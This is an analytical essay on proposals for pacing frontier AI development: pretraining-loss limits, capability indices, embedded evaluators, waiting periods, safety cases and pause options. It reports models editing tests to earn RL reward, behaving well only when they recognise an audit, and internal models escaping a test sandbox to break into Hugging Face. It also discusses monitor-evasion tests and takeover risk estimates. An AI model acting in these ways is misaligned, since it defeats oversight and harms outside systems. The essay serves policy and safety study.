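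A company can also measure held-out loss at every checkpoint during pretraining, so it can see a limit approaching. If the model reaches the limit, the company can store the checkpoint and stop before RL has taught the model to carry out long tasks as an agent. Tests of the finished model's skills are much less informative at this stage, because the model has yet to learn many of them.

Governments or companies could cap training compute instead, which is easier to define, but models could still improve under the cap through better algorithms. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, considers perplexity a much better basis than compute alone because a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research appears to come from more efficient use of compute. If a company halved the compute needed to reach a given loss, it could train a better model under a compute cap, while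 a loss limit would only let it reach the same loss with less compute.

### Concessions and reactions

Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly improves what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. For example, OpenAI's o3 came out two months after GPT-4.5 and had a higher loss, but it scored better on many benchmarks because OpenAI had trained it to reason. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3. Pachocki presumably means the proposal's "other measurements" to cover such cases, but he does not name them. In reply, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but he doubted that it could be the sole basis for a limit, partly because it doesn't reflect gains from RL.

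Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed the figures and hoped other companies would publish theirs. She called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" in many possible schemes for pacing AI (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, also wants every frontier developer to publish its losses, but he thinks loss misses "at least half the picture" because it covers only pretraining. He reads the flat stretch in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 as evidence that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after pretraining.

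Mowshowitz thinks the trend among one company's related models matters more at first than comparisons between companies, whose tokenizers, data and training methods differ. Tokenizers alone can have a large effect on loss. Suppose two companies' models compress the same code equally well, to 0.274 bits per byte (a byte is roughly one character). If the first model's tokens average four bytes and the second's average three, their losses per token are 0.76 and 0.57. The gap of 0.19 is almost as large as OpenAI's whole decline in loss from GPT-3.5 to 0.76.

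If only trends within a company are reliable, developers cannot all adopt a shared limit such as 0.70. Each would need its own limit, perhaps defined as a certain improvement over its last model, and they would have to agree on which improvements were equivalent. Suleyman could compare Microsoft's model with OpenAI's only because the companies use the same tokenizer and Microsoft had access to OpenAI's test data, which he called a special case. He suggested that future comparisons might use bits per byte, which would remove the difference in the example above but not differences in training data.

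The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement. He also worries that testing on code may exaggerate recent progress, because companies now train their models on more code, and a model could become much better at predicting code while improving less at everything else. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact but allows that it could be, since OpenAI admits that it held out only a small amount of data. He also raises a concern about the larger vocabulary that OpenAI adopted with GPT-4o. Its longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction, losses after the change would look too high compared with earlier ones, and part of the curve's flat stretch could be an artefact of the new vocabulary.

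Other measures also give some reason for caution. The research group Epoch AI combines results on many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither ECI nor a second index shows the break in trend that appears in OpenAI's losses. To explain this difference, METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

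### How much a cap could slow progress

If companies stopped lowering their losses, models would still improve through RL and better use of reasoning. The best estimate so far of how fast they would improve comes from Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, published on 30 November 2026. He studied open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so that he could run the base models and measure their losses himself.

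Vladimir Ivanov took every reasoning model for which he could find both an ECI score and the base model, except one that was too large for his machine. This left 19 models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. He measured each base model's loss on text that had appeared after the models' training data ended, and adjusted for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted a straight-line relation:

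predicted ECI = a + (b × base model's loss) + (c × release date)

Here a, b and c are constants fitted to the data. The one that matters for a cap is c, which estimates how much ECI rises in a year among models with the same loss. The estimate was 6.9 points, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0, and the formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Over the same period the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year. The yearly rise at the same loss was therefore 52% of that rate, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

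Ivanov concludes that, if the result carries over to the leading companies' closed models, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Suppose the best model is 20 ECI points short of a level that worries regulators. Without the cap, at 13.3 points a year, developers would reach that level in about 18 months. With the cap, at 6.9 points a year, they would still reach it, but in about 35 months, which would leave nearly a year and a half more to improve monitoring. Ivanov thinks this delay could still be worthwhile, and that half speed might even be the right pace.

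Ivanov's result is also relevant to Ord's point about code. He measured loss separately on web pages, code and a miscellaneous collection of text. Models that did well on one collection generally did well on the others, and the choice of collection hardly changed his estimate. This suggests that it is reasonable to compare open-weight models by their loss on code. The result is weaker evidence about OpenAI, whose mix of training data may have shifted more sharply towards code.

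Ivanov is unsure whether his estimate applies to closed models, especially once a cap leaves later training and longer reasoning as the only ways to improve. Companies would then presumably move people and computing from pretraining into those areas, and progress at a fixed loss could exceed 6.9 points a year. But progress could also fall below that rate, because his formula adds the effect of loss to the effect of time, and the developers in his sample could build on better base models as they went. If RL yields less and less on the same base model, a long cap would slow progress by more than half. His sample of 19 models over 18 months is too small to show which effect would be larger.

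At OpenAI, a closed company, pretraining loss barely moved for almost three years after GPT-4, while the models improved greatly through later training. Nobody had imposed a cap, and OpenAI might have progressed faster if its loss had kept falling. Still, this rough evidence makes it seem unlikely that a loss limit alone would nearly halt progress.

### What the proposal leaves open

Pachocki does not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect. The link between a loss of 0.76 and new mathematics became clear only afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The range of 0.68 to 0.70 is therefore an informed guess, and a cautious limit would be somewhat above it.

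The choice also affects companies unequally. With a limit of 0.75, OpenAI would soon have to wait, while Microsoft could continue from 0.819 and catch up. OpenAI may be unwilling to give up some of its lead unless it trusts the others to stop at the same point. Altman, its chief executive, has endorsed shared limits and linked the discussion to the White House Accords. He wrote that AI companies agreed under the Accords to establish safety standards. But neither his endorsement nor Microsoft's disclosure is a promise to stop at a particular loss.

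Developers would also have to decide which stages of training the limit covers. Mid-training in the K2-Horizon run, for example, had the same objective as pretraining. If the limit applied only to pretraining, a company could stop pretraining just above the limit and lower the loss further in mid-training. The limit would have to cover every stage in which the model learns mainly by predicting text.

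The monitoring milestone is even less definite. Pachocki gives the example of a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring but doesn't say how well it must work. Stelling and colleagues apply a scheme that pairs a capability threshold with a measurable threshold for the safeguard. Here, the safeguard threshold might be catching 99 of every 100 sabotage attempts planted by testers. Even then, developers would have to test the monitor on models with losses above the limit and rely on it for models with losses below, which Pachocki expects to be better at recognising tests. A monitor that passed on the first group could fail on the second, so the test would need some margin.

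Finally, someone has to check the results. Pachocki suggests that companies agree on common ways to test models and examine one another's safety claims. But outsiders cannot reproduce OpenAI's loss figures, because the test text is its private code. If OpenAI released the code, other developers could train on it and lower their scores without building better models. Developers could also make a measured loss look artificially high. Ivanov's method, which uses recent text and adjusts for tokenizers, could be a starting point for a common test. To run it on closed models, an outside body would need text that no company had seen, and the companies would have to agree to share their base models' predicted probabilities.

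## The case for several capability measures and outside evaluators

Twelve days after Pachocki proposed shared limits based on loss, Kaplan replied for Anthropic with a broader scheme. He agrees with Pachocki about the danger. Nobody is certain how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend, so Kaplan wants to avoid letting them build ever more capable successors (recursive self-improvement) without human oversight. But he doubts that loss alone can show when to slow down.

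Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning, since it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of his article, describes the rest of his proposal, in which companies would also track the finished model's score on a capability index, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, including how much people still take part. Independent evaluators inside each company would test its unreleased models, and companies would wait some days before using a new model in their research.

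These measures fill different gaps. A capability index reflects the effects of RL, which loss does not, but only late in the process. A model's ability to evade monitoring indicates risk. A company could test this by giving the model an ordinary programming job along with a forbidden side task, such as copying a password, and counting how often the monitor misses the side task. The model's effect on research matters because faster research leaves less time to prepare for the next model.

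A company would still need a rule for combining the four measures. Suppose each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm at any checkpoint. If one alarm is enough to start a review, about 19% of checkpoints will lead to an unnecessary review. If all four measures must raise an alarm, false alarms almost disappear, but so do warnings about a model that is dangerous in only one respect. An unnecessary review takes only a few days of work, so the first rule seems better.

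### How a capability index works

A single benchmark can't distinguish between models that all get nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong, so an index combines easy and hard benchmarks on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method resembles item response theory, which exam designers use to compare people who have answered different questions by estimating each person's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

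Here the AI model takes the place of the person and a whole benchmark takes the place of the question. The chance of passing one question becomes the share of the benchmark that the model should get right:

predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases from there, and it is steep when the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard. If a model's capability exceeds the difficulty by 0.5, it should score 88% on a benchmark with a slope of 4 but only 62% on one with a slope of 1.

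The formula can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and the easier one has a difficulty of 0. An old model scores 73% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 1. It scores 27% on the hard one, so that benchmark's difficulty is 2. A new model takes only the hard benchmark and scores 88%, so its capability is 4. The formula predicts, without anyone having to run the test, that the new model would score 98% on the easy benchmark.

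Real results never fit together this neatly, and the slopes are also unknown, so software adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty for extreme values. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because such models do little to connect the rest.

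Kaplan uses Anthropic's own version of the index. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic introduced this version with its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview and uses it to combine internal and external benchmarks. Internal tests are harder for other developers to train on, but outsiders can't recompute a score that depends on them.

### A scale without a natural unit

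The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Doubling them all and halving the slopes changes none either. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch AI publishes its index on a different scale, where they score 130 and 150, so one unit on the first scale equals about 24 points on the second. Because the scale is arbitrary, these scores don't show that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

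The size of every interval on the scale depends on the curve that the statisticians assumed. This is a more serious problem than the arbitrary zero and unit, which Celsius also has. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, for example, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%. The scores don't establish that these gains are equal, and a different S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well while stretching some parts of the scale. Benchmark designers also choose tasks that distinguish between current models, so a steady rise in the index may partly reflect those choices.

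A fixed limit on an index, say a score of 180, depends only on the order of models, which is much more robust than the distances between them. A rule about the rate of progress, such as Anthropic's threshold for a doubling, needs equal intervals if it relies on an index, so that a one-point gain means the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Refitting the formula with new results can also change old scores, so a company with a fixed limit would have to keep the version of the index it used to set the limit, or convert the limit after each refit.

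To relate their capability scale to a familiar unit, Ho and colleagues compared it with a model's time horizon, the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Frontier capability was rising by 0.55 units a year, which by their formula multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6 each year. Hours are easier to understand than index points, but the problem of measurement remains. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR, which developed the time-horizon data, is finding the relevant abilities harder to test as they grow.

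A single number also averages out a model's particular strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. A model could be unusually good at hacking and still have a modest index score, so a company would need separate tests for the skills it fears most.

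### What loss leaves out

Kaplan's main evidence against relying on loss comes from the losses OpenAI published, which he compared with scores on Anthropic's index. Epoch AI's public scores allow a check:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index, with 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 (124.2 to 130.7) |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 (140.9 to 143.7) |
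| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 (134.9 to 139.4) |

o1 scored about 15 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's index, with practically the same loss. The best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index since September 2024, so RL and longer reasoning together added about a year of progress that didn't show up in loss. GPT-4.5 scored 12 points below o3 despite its lower loss. Epoch AI's intervals for those two models don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be noise. The indices share a method, so their agreement is not fully independent evidence, but it makes it unlikely that the pattern comes from Anthropic's private tests.

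Anthropic's models show the same thing. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, while their index scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. (Anthropic measured these losses differently from OpenAI, so the two companies' figures are not comparable.) In 2026, similar index gains came with very different drops in loss. The loss fell by 0.002 from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 and by 0.011 from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, while the index rose by 4.7 and 4.8 points.

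Over longer periods, lower loss still goes with higher capability. Anthropic's newest internal model, from November, has the company's lowest loss (0.225) and highest index score (186.3). A company can reasonably treat a low loss as a reason to test early, which is the role Kaplan gives it. But a high loss after heavy RL does not mean that a model is weak.

### Heavier RL on smaller models

Kaplan also objects to using loss as a limit because companies could distort the figure at little expense, and because a cap on pretraining alone might make models less safe. A company that had reached the cap could take a smaller, cheaper base model and train it much harder with RL. It could even move next-token prediction into the RL stage, which a limit on pretraining alone would not cover.

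Heavy RL is risky because it strengthens whatever behavior the scoring program rewards. If the program rewards a model when its code passes a set of tests, and the developers forgot to stop the model from editing those tests, the model may learn to change the tests instead of fixing the code. Further training will then reinforce the habit. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, so some mistakes of this kind are likely. Kaplan links some recently reported alignment incidents to faulty environments.

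He supports the argument with an automated audit of four Claude models that entered post-training, the stages after pretraining, in the same batch. The audit gave each a score for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better:

| Model, from smallest to largest base model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

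Kaplan's explanation is that a more capable base model generalises better from alignment training. He calls the evidence preliminary and notes that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested. This matters because a model that recognises an audit may behave well only while the audit lasts. Pachocki expects models with lower losses to recognise tests more often. If he is right, the same four scores might also reflect audits becoming less reliable.

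The sample is also very small, with only four scores, which would fall in exactly this order once in 24 times even if the base model made no difference. And the comparison is between larger and smaller base models, while Kaplan's warning is about giving a small one much more RL. A more informative experiment would give copies of one base model light, moderate and heavy RL, then audit each copy with tests it was unlikely to recognise.

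The opposing worry is that stronger pretraining makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, and Kaplan concedes that there is evidence for it. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought became somewhat less legible, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought when asked. Kaplan replies that monitor models can improve along with the models they watch. That helps with suspicious steps that are visible but subtle, and much less with steps the model never writes down, although a monitor could still watch what the model does.

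Kaplan concludes that restricting pretraining while leaving RL unrestricted is the greater risk. His evidence for this isn't conclusive, but it is a good reason to accompany any limit on loss with a limit on capability after RL. A company that replaced pretraining with RL would then still be subject to the capability limit.

### Why training compute is a weak indicator

Several laws identify frontier models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10^26. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes about six operations per parameter for each token. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. Many models activate only some of their parameters for each token, which lowers the count.

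According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Many took far fewer, and some of the models under 10^26 advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any run above 10^26, even if it did not limit the pace of its research.

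If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in the example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, after two years a run of 10^26 operations achieves what would once have taken nine times as many. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers. That tenfold cut would offset about two years of algorithmic progress at the same rate.

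Reasoning adds another gap, because a model that reasons for longer about each answer uses more computing after training. In January 2025, months after the first reasoning models appeared, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that AI laws relied largely on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the path to more advanced AI.

Compute thresholds are still useful because a company knows roughly how much compute a run will take before it starts, so a law can use that figure to decide who has to carry out tests. Kaplan also thinks compute is perhaps the most important resource for AI research overall, since experiments, synthetic data and RL all use so much of it. A limit on a company's total research compute might therefore work better than a limit on each run. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose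 of pacing?*, propose a definition for such a limit. They want it to be simple enough for experts to agree on and hard to evade by relabelling the work, and they would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress.

### Evaluators inside the companies

All of these measurements come from the companies, and the models that matter most may be ones outsiders have never used. Anthropic's November model scored 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, its best released model, and is already the strongest model in use inside the company. The choice of settings also affects comparisons. In Kaplan's data, Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public one.

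An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works within a company with access similar to an employee's. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to using embedded evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wants them to check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. He cites the precedent of banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside employees. OpenAI later made a similar commitment. In November, Amodei said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he proposed including them in legislation, along with speed limits on self-improvement.

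*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out the access such evaluators need. They need access to infrastructure, including monitoring systems, training environments and internal models. They also need to interview staff, join meetings, and read documents such as test results, agents' logs and incident reports. Their access should match that of employees who do similar work, and a company that refuses a request should explain why. To check Kaplan's measures, evaluators would presumably also want the loss logs and checkpoints, the settings behind each index score, and records of how much research was done by AI.

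Two early assessments show the uses and limits of such access. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems with which Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which internal models had escaped a restricted test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators couldn't question the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly, and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

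Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information before publication, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether the omissions affected their conclusions. A senior employee would be accountable for the company's response. Serious concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and to a government if other mechanisms failed.

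Companies have some reason to hesitate over outside evaluators, who may see trade secrets or uncover something legally awkward, and who take up staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, limiting what they can take off site and making them wait before they join a competitor. These problems seem manageable, given that nuclear plants and food producers already accept on-site inspection. A harder problem is that evaluators can raise an alarm under this proposal, but the decision to stop remains with the company unless a government intervenes. For a limit on training to be binding, the company would have to commit in advance to what happens when evaluators find that a run has passed it.

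### A delay before research use

Kaplan also supports Amodei's idea of a waiting period of some days between the end of a new frontier model's training and its first use in AI capabilities research. This would give evaluators time to test the model before it could help to build its successor. A waiting period is different from delaying training, as Anthropic did when it postponed its next pretraining run. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes that decision from Amodei's November essay.

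A few days would be enough to run automated benchmarks and perhaps some deeper tests, but not to repeat METR's three-week study of Anthropic's monitoring. Evaluators would therefore have to start much of the work on checkpoints during training, then use the waiting period to confirm the results on the finished model.

The delay would slow progress only modestly. Suppose a company produces a new internal model every 45 days, and each one depends on research done by the previous model. A 10-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 55 days, so the company would produce about 18% fewer models a year. The effect would be smaller if researchers could keep using the old model during the wait. The main benefit of waiting is the chance to find a problem before the new model influences the training of the next one.

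Some critics think that is far too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's November essay a step in the right direction but thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. If Lifland is right about how long alignment will take, a wait of some days is mostly useful as a chance for a company to decide whether to stop for longer.

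A waiting period also needs a precise start and a clear list of forbidden uses. Otherwise, a company could use a late checkpoint before declaring that training had ended, or describe an experiment on training methods as safety research. The rule would have to cover checkpoints, and counting doubtful cases as capabilities research, as Westover and Sheffield prefer, would make it harder to mislabel experiments. Embedded evaluators could then check the model's logs for forbidden uses during the wait.

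## The case for deciding on safety evidence

Two models can have the same capability score and pose very different risks. Suppose one company trains its model in a sealed environment and checks everything the model does, while another gives an equally capable model internet access and reads a small sample of its actions. A high score gives both companies a reason to ask whether the next stage of training is safe, but the answer depends on other things, such as how well the environment is sealed and whether the model would try to escape. Some researchers therefore want a run to continue only if its developers can show that continuing is safe.

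### The parts of a safety case

Safety-critical industries have an established format for presenting safety evidence, the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to training, so developers would explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. "Safe enough" means that the risk is acceptable, so someone first has to decide how much risk to accept.

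A safety case begins with a claim. For example, a company might claim that over the next month of RL, there is less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that the model will break into an outside system. For that to happen, the model has to make a serious attempt, its sandbox (the sealed environment it runs in) has to fail, and the monitors have to miss what is happening. The company then needs evidence for each step. It might estimate a 1 in 100 chance of an attempt from audits of the model's behaviour, a 1 in 50 chance of sandbox failure from staged attacks, and a 1 in 10 chance that the monitors miss an attack from attacks planted to test them. Multiplying these gives 1 in 50,000, well below the claimed limit of 1 in 10,000.

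Finally, a reviewer has to accept the case, and a good one might reject it. The multiplication assumes the failures are independent, but a model skilled enough to escape the sandbox may also be skilled enough to fool the monitors. If a model that escaped could always fool the monitors, they would add no protection and the chance would be 1 in 5,000, twice what the company claimed. The test results are the same in both calculations, so a reviewer who saw only the results would miss the problem.

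Requiring a safety case also reverses the burden of proof, because a run then stops unless the evidence is good enough, whereas a deviation rule lets it continue unless a reading is bad. The difference matters most when evidence is limited. If testers give a model 300 chances to sabotage a task and it takes none of them, a deviation rule would let the run continue. But a model that sabotaged 1% of tasks would still get through 300 trials without an incident about 5% of the time. If a safety case required the company to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below 1 in 1,000, the run could not continue until the model had completed about 3,000 trials without sabotage.

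OpenAI already expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is a false alarm. It published this rule in August, when it was also holding back its largest planned RL run to gather more evidence of alignment.

The drawback is that companies will sometimes stop safe runs. That seems acceptable for the most capable models, because a company can resume a paused run but may be unable to undo a serious failure. The same caution would be excessive for small experiments.

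### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's guidelines, published on 28 September 2026, require documentation before a frontier RL run continues, and this documentation should ideally amount to a safety case. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes three layers of technical safeguards that the documentation must cover. These layers correspond to the three steps in the invented example.

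The first layer is alignment training, which should make the model less likely to misbehave. People and automated tools review the training data, and AI agents look for faulty RL environments that would reward cheating. The company also tracks whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test. The second layer is containment. Engineers have to secure the sandbox and the research infrastructure beneath it, keep attacking them to find weaknesses, and store tamper-proof records of what agents do. The third layer is monitoring that catches nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert by its deadline, the run pauses automatically.

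Under the operating rules, a team member who did not write the safety case looks for flaws in its argument and estimates the risk separately in a dissent report, to which the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. A senior leader is directly responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and the company takes this into account in performance reviews. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.

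If someone finds a problem after approval that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, the company has to activate its plan for pausing every affected run.

After a serious misalignment incident, researchers look for the cause in the training process. They might repeat part of the training with one element removed, or resample the model's behaviour from the same starting point. Employees can request the original transcripts. The company must notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings and remedies once the investigation ends.

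These rules are demanding, but as 卜 describes them, they set no level of risk at which a reviewer must refuse. OpenAI was still putting them into practice when it published them. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. An AI company has much less reason to assume that its next model will behave like the present one than an aircraft maker has to assume that the same physics will apply to its next wing.

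Five days later, David Robinson, who had led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, published an essay in *The Atlantic* on why he left. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wants AI companies to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant, and he blames OpenAI's culture more than a lack of rules. He thinks the company rushes from one release to the next and gives staff too little time to be careful. OpenAI says it continues to improve its safeguards. If Robinson is right, a written procedure will help only as far as the company gives staff time to follow it.

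### Checkpoints for a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers what would happen if the US government took control of developing AGI, AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. The technical team would have to present a safety case at four points:

- before pretraining, once the plans are final
- after pretraining, before any later stage of training
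- before the project uses the model internally, with separate approval possible for each use
- before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing.

A civilian board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would have to approve each step by a supermajority. A team that could not make its case would have to stop, even if only because the science was not ready. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that US reactor designers must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years, and she wants the board to set numerical thresholds for AI too. A separate team that played no part in managing the risks would estimate the probability of each bad outcome before the project moved to the next checkpoint.

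Between checkpoints, any member of the technical staff could halt a run through a designated contact. The project would keep the contact away from the model so that the model could not manipulate them. The employee might have to justify the halt within an hour. Pauses longer than that would need approval from more senior people, and the board would make the final decision. The President could also order a halt, for instance during a diplomatic crisis. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can stop production. She recognises that a saboteur could abuse the power, but the need for senior approval would limit the damage.

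Under this scheme, a long RL run could begin after the second checkpoint and finish before the third without a board vote, and frontier companies now do much of their riskiest training in that period. OpenAI's requirement deals with this better because it applies to continuing a run. Hastings-Woodhouse partly fills the gap with reports at regular intervals, whenever effective compute grows by a set factor, and whenever a model shows a listed capability. These triggers would be well below the level that requires a pause, so the board would have time to investigate.

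She also concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and that developers may be able to train such models before anyone can write one. Since she would still require a safety case, she concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary.

### A pause that waits for no indicator

If no convincing safety case is possible yet, the burden of proof requires a pause regardless of the latest progress measurements. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by a group that forecasts AI development, puts a mandated pause first among four options for the US government. The group suggests working through the options from simplest to most demanding, but choosing only one of the middle two.

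| Option | Example of the rule | What auditors check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing to serve outside customers | That none goes to training |
| 2. Minimum shares of computing | At least 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | How companies use their computing |
| 3. Limit on AI used for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Whether a model's work counts as AI research |
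| 4. Maximum risk | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month | The safety of the whole operation |

The government could impose the pause with almost no preparation, because nobody would need to agree on an index or a forecast. Companies could still make progress, for example by stockpiling training data or making existing models cheaper to run. The AI Futures Project sees the pause as a stopgap until rules that allow training are ready, and would consider skipping it if catastrophic capabilities seemed far enough away.

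In the second option, the government would use capability measurements to adjust the shares of computing that companies must devote to safety research. Companies would have to publish this research, so one that used the computing to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The third option would extend the waiting period that Amodei and Kaplan support from days to nine months.

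The AI Futures Project considers the fourth option the best if a government can carry it out well. Several outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk from each company's plans, and the government would average their estimates. A company could then advance when it had a strong safety case, or lower its risk by choosing a less efficient but safer design. Under a fixed share of computing, most of the extra time comes while models are still fairly weak. The group would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and the models are more useful for safety research.

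The 1% monthly figure comes from an illustration in which an unrestricted race has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation lowers this to about 40% while the US stays ahead of China. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month, the chance that none of them has caused a takeover after 17 months is 0.99^51, or about 60%. The group makes clear that the inputs are guesses and calls the threshold "enormously high". US aviation rules allow a 1 in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A 1% monthly risk is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, which is about 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the outcome would be far worse.

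The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped, in response to the common objection that a US pause would let China win. It puts the American lead at four to eight months, but expects catching up to take longer because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and methods. It adds that security at US companies is weak enough for China to steal the results of a race. A year's pause would be useful only if companies and regulators spent it improving their safeguards.

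The pause still requires a judgement about capability, because someone has to decide when it starts. The group is confident that strong restrictions should begin roughly when AI fully automates coding. Its members disagree about whether to start sooner, but all would pilot moderate restrictions immediately.

### Who writes the case and who judges it

A company that wants to continue a run can write a safety case to support that decision, because it chooses the claim, the tests and the assumptions. A long, orderly document may also reassure people who would have worried about a bad test score. The main remedy is outside review. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own goals while appearing to cooperate. The reviewers found "important gaps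 and shortcomings", which they attributed to the state of the field rather than to Google DeepMind in particular. Outsiders could identify these weaknesses because the company had written down its reasoning. The reviewers worry that published criticism could discourage companies from sharing their safety cases, which is a reason to make sharing compulsory.

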